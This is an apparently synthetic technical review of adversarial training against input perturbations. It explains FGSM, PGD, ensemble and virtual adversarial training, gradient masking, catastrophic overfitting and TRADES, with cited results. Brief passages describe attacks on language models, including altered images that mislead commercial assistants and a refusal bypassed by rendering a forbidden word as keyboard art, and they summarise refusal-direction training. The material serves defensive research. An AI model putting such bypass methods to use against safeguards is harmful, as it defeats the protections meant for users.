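# Training against adversarial directions: adversarial training, Jacobian penalties and the need to specify the attack in advance

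## What an adversarial direction is and what a defender must know in advance

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. In the textbook case, someone alters a photograph too slightly for people to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes this as an evasion attack, an attack on a finished model through its inputs, and cites examples against spam filters from 2004. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently showed that an attacker can find such changes for neural networks by using the model's derivatives. The weakness has persisted through several generations of models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that images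 subtly altered with long-known methods led GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial systems to answer confidently about the wrong picture.

One family of defences trains the model to ignore the changes that would fool it. Adversarial training does this with perturbed inputs, generated against the model as it learns. A related approach adds a penalty to the training objective for sensitivity to small input changes. A common caveat is that both may protect only against the kinds of attack anticipated in training. *E-SMAD* (2026), which proposes a defence built from several models, credits adversarial training with robustness against "specific attack types used during training". For language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing defences as "built for known classes of attacks". A stronger version of the caveat is that the defender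 must know the harmful directions in advance. Whether that is true depends on how "direction" and "know" are defined.

### Loss, gradient, norm and budget

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, computes one score per class, and picks the class with the highest score. The loss is a number that measures how badly those scores fit the correct label, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The input gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed. For an image, it contains one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value. For ten classes and 3,072 input values, it has ten rows and 3,072 columns, and the input gradient is a weighted sum of its rows.

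An adversarial direction is a direction in input space, or in a model's internal activations, along which a small change raises the loss sharply. Researchers mostly measure the size of a change with one of three norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, the l2 norm is the straight-line length of the change (the square root of the summed squares), and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The budget, written epsilon, is the largest size allowed in the chosen norm, and the perturbation set is the set of changes an attacker is assumed to be able to make. In a very common set for images, each pixel value can change by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

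Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs perturbed by a stated attack within a stated budget, and the figure means little unless both the attack and the budget are given. Clean and robust accuracy can differ widely. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, at a budget of 8/255. The models had clean accuracies of 82 to 94% and robust accuracies of 27 to 64%.

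### A linear example

An image in the CIFAR-10 format has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which gives 3,072 values, each rescaled here to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight of plus or minus 0.01, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The image shows a cat and scores 0.5, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

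For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, each by the full 8/255. A single change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.0003. Together, all 3,072 changes lower it by about 0.96, from 0.5 to −0.46, which changes the predicted label from cat to dog.

Suppose instead that a coin toss decides the sign of each change. The individual effects are as large as before, but about half raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical change in the score (its standard deviation) is √3,072 × 0.0003, or about 0.017. The worst direction is therefore √3,072, or about 55, times as effective as random signs with changes of the same size. It flips this image's classification at slightly over 4/255 per value, while random signs would need about 230/255, nearly the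 whole range from black to white, for a typical draw to move the score that far.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's score. With n inputs, an average weight size of m and a limit of epsilon on the change to each input, the score can move by epsilon × m × n. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With a limit of 0.25 per pixel, its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on attacked ones. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) later corrected the rate of growth. Starting weights are normally set roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the damage grows as √n rather than n.

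*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives, up to constant factors, how much larger random noise must be than an attack to change a linear classifier's output. When perturbations are measured in the l-infinity norm, this ratio is the l1 norm of the weights divided by their l2 norm. For n inputs, equal-sized weights give a ratio of √n, and randomly drawn weights give a ratio of the same order. If one weight dominates and the rest are near zero, the ratio drops to about 1, because only one input matters and noise changes it about as much as an attacker would. The paper extends the result to classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the data, and its experiments on deep image networks support the result.

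Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attack, in both training and testing. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with plus or minus epsilon added at random to each pixel. It misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for an undefended network and 17.9% for an adversarially trained one. For testing, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attacker can search for it directly by following the gradient.

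### Why the norm changes the direction

When the weights differ in size, the worst direction depends on which norm limits the attack. In the example the weights are equal in size, so the worst l-infinity change and the worst l2 change point the same way, and an attacker with an l1 budget gains nothing by preferring one pixel value to another. Suppose a single weight is 0.03 and the others stay at 0.01. An attacker with an l-infinity budget should still move every value by the full allowance, because the limit applies to each value separately. With an l2 budget, the attacker should move the heavily weighted value three times as far as each of the others. With an l1 budget, the attacker should put the whole allowance into that one value, because the same change to any other value has a third of the effect.

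For a small change to any differentiable model, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state the rule as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} |L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \approx \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1.$$

Let L be the loss, x the input and δ a perturbation of size at most epsilon. To first order, the δ that increases L most lies along the gradient of L with respect to x if size is measured in the l2 norm, and follows only the gradient's signs if it is measured in the l-infinity norm. The largest possible increase in L also depends on the norm. It is epsilon times the sum of the absolute gradient entries for l-infinity, and epsilon times the largest absolute entry for l1. The worst direction for a given image and model is therefore defined only once a norm has been chosen.

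Deep networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far the example applies to them. Many deep networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that a network bends more often along the fast gradient sign direction (one step along the signs of the input gradient) than along a random one. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that the first-order formula closely predicts measured damage. Both findings can hold if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. In that case, the linear explanation still shows why thousands of tiny changes add up, but it is less reliable for locating the worst point, which has to be found by search.

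### Three kinds of advance knowledge

The first thing a designer has to supply is the perturbation set. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, meaning the most damaging δ in the set S for an input x with correct label y. The outer minimum is the defence, meaning the parameters θ that keep even this worst loss low on average. The procedure does not produce S, so the designer must supply it. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describe S as a domain-specific choice. Besides norm limits, they list small rotations, shifts, and images that produce similar activations inside a reference network.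 The formula also keeps y fixed while the input changes, so a designer who specifies S is asserting that no change in S alters the correct label.

Some limit is necessary, since an unrestricted attacker could swap the cat photograph for one of a dog. The limit is part of the threat model, the full statement of what an attacker can change, knows and wants. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm limits describe real attackers poorly. They argue that a defence that fails within such a limit will almost certainly fail elsewhere, but that robustness within it does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They also count an attack as breaking a defence only if it stays inside the stated threat model. If a defence is claimed to be robust to l2 changes of up to 1.5, someone who fools it with an l-infinity change below 0.1 has learned something useful about its practical value but has not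 refuted the claim. This is a fair way to judge claims, but it means that a defence can satisfy its claim and still be of little use if the set of allowed changes was badly chosen.

The defender does not need to know the worst direction inside the set in advance. At each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of inputs, searches for the allowed perturbation that does the most damage under the current parameters, and updates the parameters on the perturbed batch. Each update changes the gradients, so the algorithm has to search again at the next step, and a list of directions drawn up before training would soon be out of date.

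A list of adversarial directions would be hard to compile in advance. Mądry and colleagues searched around individual images from many random starting points with projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the allowed set of perturbations after each. They found many separate maxima that no one had specified by hand, with similar loss and at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image.

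The set of allowed changes is hard to define for text, because text is discrete and a change has to preserve meaning, which no simple norm measures. NIST gives the example of a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word but complies when the word is drawn as a picture in keyboard characters. The two requests mean the same thing but are very different strings.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a more basic difference between attacks on image classifiers and attacks that elicit harmful text. Misclassification depends on the original image, so it makes sense to look for attacks in a small region around that image. A harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt was, so there is no natural starting point to draw a region around. Counting every input that produces harmful text as an attack does not solve this, because that would include a request to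 repeat a harmful passage the user has just typed in.

Designers therefore supply something more specific, often a collection of attacks that have already worked. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, observe that adversarial training "generally requires examples of a failure in order to fix it". Designers can also name a concept and estimate its direction inside the model. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, subtract the model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones to get a "refusal" direction, then train the model to refuse even when they suppress that direction. The algorithm recomputes the direction as training proceeds, but people supply the concept and the two kinds of prompt.

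Casper and colleagues try to train without examples of the failure by perturbing a hidden layer instead of the input. The defender must still choose the layer, the norm and the maximum perturbation size, and so specifies a set of perturbations instead of a set of attacks.

The claim that the directions must be known in advance is accurate about the perturbation set and its size, and about the examples or named concept that replace the set when nobody can write one. It is misleading about the worst direction within a set, which the training algorithm finds. Two kinds of result would challenge this conclusion. If training on one set reliably protected a model against changes outside it, the designer would need to know less in advance. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' derivation covers only the norm used in training, but their experiments also showed some protection against other norms, which hints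 at this possibility. If the search often missed the worst direction, even a well-chosen set would not be enough. Exposing such misses requires an adaptive attack, which is designed against the particular defence under test.

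## Single-step adversarial training and its failure, from 2013

Early adversarial training searched for the worst direction with a single gradient step, the method that required the least computation. Models trained this way resisted that single-step attack but often failed against others, even when attackers stayed within the perturbation set used in training. The problem was the search method, which was easy to miss when researchers tested a model with the same attack they had trained it on.

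### From a slow search to one gradient step

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r to an image, measured in the l2 norm, that makes a classifier assign a chosen wrong label. They approximated it by using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to minimise c‖r‖ plus the loss for the wrong label, and adjusting the weight c. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on a separate set of images.

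They then mixed such examples into the training data for a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and kept replacing part of the pool with new ones. The network's error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with only a penalty on large weights. They got the improvement only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. The aim at this stage was better accuracy on clean digits. The method was too slow for wide use because it ran a full optimisation for every training example.

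Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with one gradient computation. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the attack from the linear example to any network, moving every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For a deep network, this is the worst l-infinity change only if the loss rises in a nearly straight line across the whole perturbation set. Training minimises a mixture of clean and perturbed loss,

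$$\alpha\,L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y),$$

with α = 0.5 in all their experiments.

This training cut error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9% at a budget of 0.25 per pixel. Error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. The trained network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM images computed on the undefended network, slightly more than the 17.9% for images computed on the trained network itself. This was odd, because an attacker with the model's own gradients should do better than one without them.

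### Virtual adversarial training

FGSM needs the correct label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed that requirement by penalising any change in the model's output, right or wrong. For each input x, the method looks for the perturbation r, within an l2 budget, that most changes the predicted class probabilities. It then adds to the training loss the penalty

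$$\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x+r)\big),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

An ordinary gradient step cannot find this r. At r = 0 the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The method therefore uses curvature. Close to x, the divergence grows roughly as ½rᵀHr, where H is its matrix of second derivatives, and the worst direction is the one H stretches most. Power iteration finds this direction by starting from a random vector and repeatedly multiplying by H and rescaling. The algorithm doesn't need to compute H itself, because the gradient of the divergence a small step along the current vector approximates the product. Miyato's group found one round sufficient in practice, according to *Adversarial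 Lipschitz Regularization* (2019).

Since the penalty needs no labels, it also works on unlabelled data. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) reported the best results of the time on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, when only some of the training images had labels. These results measure accuracy on clean images. The designer has to specify less than in FGSM training, but still chooses the norm and the budget.

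### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied single-step training to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack raised their FGSM-trained network's accuracy, from 76.6% on clean photographs to as much as 88.7% on FGSM-perturbed ones.

Their explanation is that FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label and produces a pattern simple and predictable enough for the network to recognise, so the network can infer the label from the perturbation. They named this effect label leaking and found that it vanished when the attack took many steps or did not use the correct label.

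Kurakin and colleagues therefore trained against a single step towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Accuracy on images perturbed this way rose from about 30% to about 74%, close to the clean accuracy of 77.6%. An attack that repeated the step in small increments undid nearly all of the gain. When it could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, the trained network classified 1.5% of the resulting images correctly, against 0.7% for an undefended one. Networks trained with one fixed perturbation size became robust only at that size, so the researchers drew a size at random for each image.

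They found it somewhat reassuring that multi-step perturbations computed on one network seldom fooled another. An attacker without access to the model would therefore have to rely on single-step perturbations, which the trained network appeared to resist.

### A model that spoils the attack

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that this resistance was largely an illusion. Single-step training lowers the loss at the point FGSM generates, and a flexible network can achieve this in two ways that satisfy the training objective equally well. It can lower the loss throughout the perturbation set, as the designer intends, or it can bend the loss surface near each image so that FGSM generates a harmless point while the loss stays high elsewhere.

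A single pixel value can illustrate the second case. Suppose that increasing it lowers the loss slightly over the first 1/255 and then raises it steeply, while decreasing it has almost no effect. The loss gradient at the original image is negative, so FGSM decreases the value by the full 8/255, which is the wrong direction. An attacker who first moves the value slightly past the dip and computes the gradient there finds that increasing it raises the loss.

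Tramèr and colleagues examined the ImageNet network that Kurakin's group had trained and found that training had damaged the single-step attack itself. The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations (1 if they point the same way, 0 if perpendicular) was 0.02, compared with 0.13 in an undefended network. The gradients were larger on average than before. Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weak against other models. They fooled an undefended Inception v4 network 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from an undefended Inception v3.

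This is gradient masking, which *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes as denying the attacker a useful gradient without making the decision boundary secure. Two simple attacks exposed it. One of them takes a random-sign step with half the perturbation budget, then uses the rest for a gradient step from the new position. It raised the trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%, while an attack that took two gradient steps reached only 58.3%. A random first step therefore worked better than one that followed the network's local gradient.

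The second attack transfers perturbations from other networks. The table gives Tramèr and colleagues' error rates on ImageNet at a budget of 16/256. "Own gradient" means one step computed on the model under attack, and "transferred" means the most damaging of 20 attacks computed on networks not used in training.

| Network and training | Clean | Own gradient | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
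| Inception v3, single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

After single-step training, perturbations computed on other models did more damage than those computed from the model's own gradient. The MNIST figures from 2014 showed the same reversal, but it was much smaller.

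The "ensemble" rows show results for the proposed remedy, ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of its perturbations from other trained networks whose parameters stay fixed. The model in training cannot weaken those perturbations by changing the shape of its own loss surface. Using three outside networks instead of two barely changed the transferred error for Inception v3 (33.4%), and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that separating the attack from the model mattered more than the variety of networks.

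Ensemble training protected models against transferred attacks, and the Inception ResNet v2 version came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition. It did not protect against attackers who could compute the model's gradients and used a random start or several steps, and error rates under those attacks were similar to those after ordinary single-step training. The accompanying theorem bounds the error only for future attackers who are not "much stronger" than those used in training, so this defence also depends on an assumption about the attack.

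In each of these failures, the designers had chosen the right norm and budget for the test, but the trained networks were still vulnerable to perturbations within those limits. A defence therefore needs both a perturbation set and a rule for finding the worst point in it during training. A model trained against one rule may learn to defeat that rule while remaining vulnerable to other perturbations in the set.

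### Catastrophic overfitting

An obvious solution is to search with many small steps, as in projected gradient descent (PGD) training, but this takes several times as much computation. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter argued that one step could be enough if it started from a random point. Their method changes each pixel by an amount drawn uniformly from the allowed range of ±8/255, takes one gradient-sign step of 10/255, and clips the total change to that range.

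On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training gave 85.2% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack. The random start and longer step raised accuracy against the attack to 46.1%, after 12 minutes of training on one graphics card. Training with seven-step PGD and the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%, so the claim that the faster method is equally effective was somewhat overstated. The faster method was also sensitive to step size, and its robust accuracy fell back to 0% with a step of 16/255 instead of 10/255.

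Wong and colleagues named the common pattern in these failures catastrophic overfitting. A network becomes moderately robust, then within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data) its accuracy against PGD drops to zero, though it remains robust to FGSM. Stopping training just before the drop left a plain FGSM model with 38.9% robust accuracy, but only 71.1% clean accuracy.

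*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measured the collapse in a network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The paper also tracked gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random point in the perturbation set around it. An alignment of 1 means that the gradient keeps its direction across the set, as in a linear model, so one step finds the worst point. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

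Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by making the training perturbations more varied, since plain FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training but pushing each pixel of the final perturbation to the full budget. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential. They proposed instead that random starts followed by clipping produce shorter perturbations, over which a linear approximation is more accurate. Plain FGSM with its step cut to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.4% and 45.6%, both with early stopping). The random start extended the workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero.

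Their proposed remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for loss of alignment:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{x,y,\eta}\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\big],$$

where η is a random point in the perturbation set. Unlike penalties on the size of the gradient, it depends only on the gradient's direction. It keeps the loss surface straight enough for a single step to be informative. FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, though it took about three times as long as FGSM training alone.

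### What causes the collapse

Loss of alignment explains why FGSM stops working as an attack, but not why training causes that loss. The derivative of FGSM's sign function is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot account for how the attack will change when the parameters change, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014. The network therefore does not reach the masked state by directly optimising against the attack.

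Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to one filter in a very small network with four filters. The filter had become an edge detector that amplified faint noise, and setting it to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify such filters in deep networks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a deep network almost completely loses features shared between classes when it collapses. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular output. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a pattern specific to each class, which the network processes through a separate internal pathway. This resembles label leaking, which was described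 ten years earlier. Retraining a collapsed network on clean images restored it, but the collapse tended to recur.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, most directly explains why training does not correct itself. Pan saved the network's weights every 100 batches of training images, and between two consecutive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along that line, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69 to 77%. Because the loss is nearly flat, gradient descent does almost nothing to pull the weights back, and noise can carry them away. This account is compatible with the backdoor explanation, which concerns what the collapsed network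 has learned rather than why training doesn't correct it. Neither lets us predict which run will fail. In Pan's experiments, merely adding measurements during training changed which runs collapsed.

Pan's fix checks accuracy against ten-step PGD after each epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy drops by more than eight percentage points. Combined with a modified single-step method, this gave 50.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, compared with 48.0% for GradAlign and 50.5% for PGD training with averaged weights. None of the four runs with this check collapsed, but that result is statistically consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The check relies on PGD, a stronger attack, to catch the failures of single-step training, and PGD can miss them too. In one run of the underlying method, PGD accuracy stayed high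 on the validation images while robustness on the test set disappeared.

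## Training against a searched worst case, from 2017

Projected gradient descent (PGD) training replaces the single gradient step with a short search of the allowed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017. The defender first fixes the set S of allowed perturbations, then trains for a low loss at the worst point in S. If the loss is low there, no attack within S can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee depends on the search finding the worst point, or one nearly as bad, and on the weight update computed there lowering the worst-case loss. Later work has challenged both assumptions.

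### One update, step by step

A common setting for CIFAR-10 is a budget of 8/255 per pixel value, with ten steps of 2/255. For each image in a batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. It changes each pixel value by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255.
2. It runs the perturbed image forward through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and works backwards to get the input gradient.
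3. It moves each pixel value by 2/255 in the direction given by the gradient's sign.
4. It returns to the perturbation set, by cutting any total change larger than 8/255 back to 8/255 and keeping each value between black and white.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken ten gradient steps.
6. It computes the loss on the final image and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to update the network.

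Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π_S moves a point outside S to the nearest point inside it. Suppose the random start raises one pixel value by 5/255 and the gradient there is positive. The change grows to 7/255, then to 9/255, which the algorithm cuts to 8/255. If the gradient for that pixel turns negative once the other pixels have moved, the change shrinks again. The allowed range is 16/255 wide, so eight steps are enough to cross it.

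The random start also makes gradient masking harder. In the earlier single-pixel example, the loss dipped over the first 1/255 of an increase, which made FGSM step in the wrong direction. A random start lands beyond that dip 7 times in 16, and from there the gradient points uphill. The algorithm draws a new start each time it returns to an image, so a small dip before a steep rise gives the network little protection.

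The ten-step search makes each weight update take about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the update itself needs one more of each. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, or about eight and 41 pairs of passes per update.

### The first results

The network trained on MNIST against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly. It scored 93.2% against the 40-step attack used in training, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 random restarts. An undefended network scored 6.4% against FGSM alone.

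CIFAR-10 was harder. The table gives Mądry and colleagues' accuracy figures for a wide network at 8/255.

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM-perturbed | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-perturbed | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training made the network resistant to attack, which FGSM training had not, but it lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Accuracy under attack was four points lower when the attack took 20 steps instead of seven, so the training search had not quite found the worst case. Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory".

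To justify trusting the search, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images per dataset. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist where gradient methods would rarely find them.

The results also depended on network size. Very small MNIST networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks could learn to classify clean digits. On CIFAR-10, making a PGD-trained network ten times wider raised its accuracy on clean images from 79.4% to 87.3%, but its accuracy against 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

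The robust MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter acts as a threshold. If a pixel value is far enough below the cut-off, the filter outputs zero whatever the attacker adds within the budget. The network learned these thresholds during adversarial training. When Mądry and colleagues tried to build the same features by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. But a threshold helps only if the attacker's changes are too small to cross it, and the trained network's accuracy fell sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3.

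### Danskin's theorem and the direction of the update

Once the search has found a bad perturbation, the weights have to change in a way that lowers the worst-case loss,

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Changing the weights can also move the worst point. PGD training ignores this, holding the perturbation fixed while it takes an ordinary gradient step. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. If a single perturbation δ* is worse than all others, and the loss is smooth enough, the gradient of φ equals the gradient of the loss at δ*. If several perturbations tie, the rate at which φ changes in a direction h is the largest of the rates for the tied perturbations:

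$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where S*(θ) is the set of perturbations that tie for worst.

Mądry and colleagues concluded that training could use any of the tied perturbations, because a step against its gradient must lower the worst-case loss φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, showed that such a step can raise φ, however small the learning rate. Mądry and colleagues had proved that φ rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction. That inference is sound for a smooth function, but φ has a kink where perturbations tie, and there it can rise in both directions.

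Cevher, who co-wrote *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, gives the simplest counterexample in lecture slides. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss. Training on δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so a descent step moves θ below zero and increases the worst-case loss.

In that example θ was already at its best value, so no step could have helped. A step can also make the worst case worse when improvement is possible. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 2) and (1, −1). Training on the first alone changes the weights by −η(1, 2), where η is the learning rate. The first loss falls by 5η, but the second rises by η, and so the worst-case loss also rises by η.

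Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, uses several perturbations per image and takes the shortest weighted average of their gradients. In the example, this average is one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second, or (1, 0). A step against it lowers both losses by η.

Near ties are not rare in real networks, although exact ties may be. Mądry and colleagues had found many separate maxima with similar losses, and Cevher shows the same pattern for searches with different starting points. A step of ordinary size that lowers the loss at one maximum can leave another as the highest. The remedy has nevertheless brought limited practical gains. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that it helped networks gain robustness faster early in training, and more stably, if they had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of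 values between layers). For the usual design, with batch normalisation and activation functions that bend sharply at zero, PGD training still worked better. They say current theory cannot explain why.

The remedy can also seem to work better than it does. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied it to a language model that classifies film reviews. Accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that substitutes words, rose from 17.8% to 56.5%. The cause was an implementation detail, the rescaling of every gradient to length one. This made the model almost 100% confident in every answer, which left the attack with little information about which substitutions were helping. Ordinary training with the same rescaling but no adversarial examples reached 47.2%. Most of the apparent robustness vanished when the researchers corrected the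 model's confidence before attacking it.

A second gap between theorem and practice is that PGD finds local maxima, which need not be the worst points in S. Mądry and colleagues answered that a local maximum is still the worst point within some smaller set around it, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that set. This is a much weaker guarantee than protection across S. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which a wrong inner solution yields a gradient of zero, so training stops making progress.

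Some guarantees hold under extra conditions. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that training converges if each search comes close enough to a maximum, by a stated criterion. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but notes that the training works well in practice, at least against the norm used in training. The case for PGD training is therefore mainly empirical, although some papers, including *Robust Alignment* (2026), still appeal to the theorem.

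### TRADES

PGD training fits the network to perturbed images only, which leaves the designer no direct control over clean accuracy. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES, which adds such a control. They split robust error into two parts. One is ordinary error on clean images. The other, boundary error, is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. The training loss has a term for each:

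$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the predicted probabilities within S, whether or not the prediction was right. This is the penalty used in virtual adversarial training, but with a multi-step search instead of the curvature estimate. β sets how much clean accuracy the designer will give up for stability.

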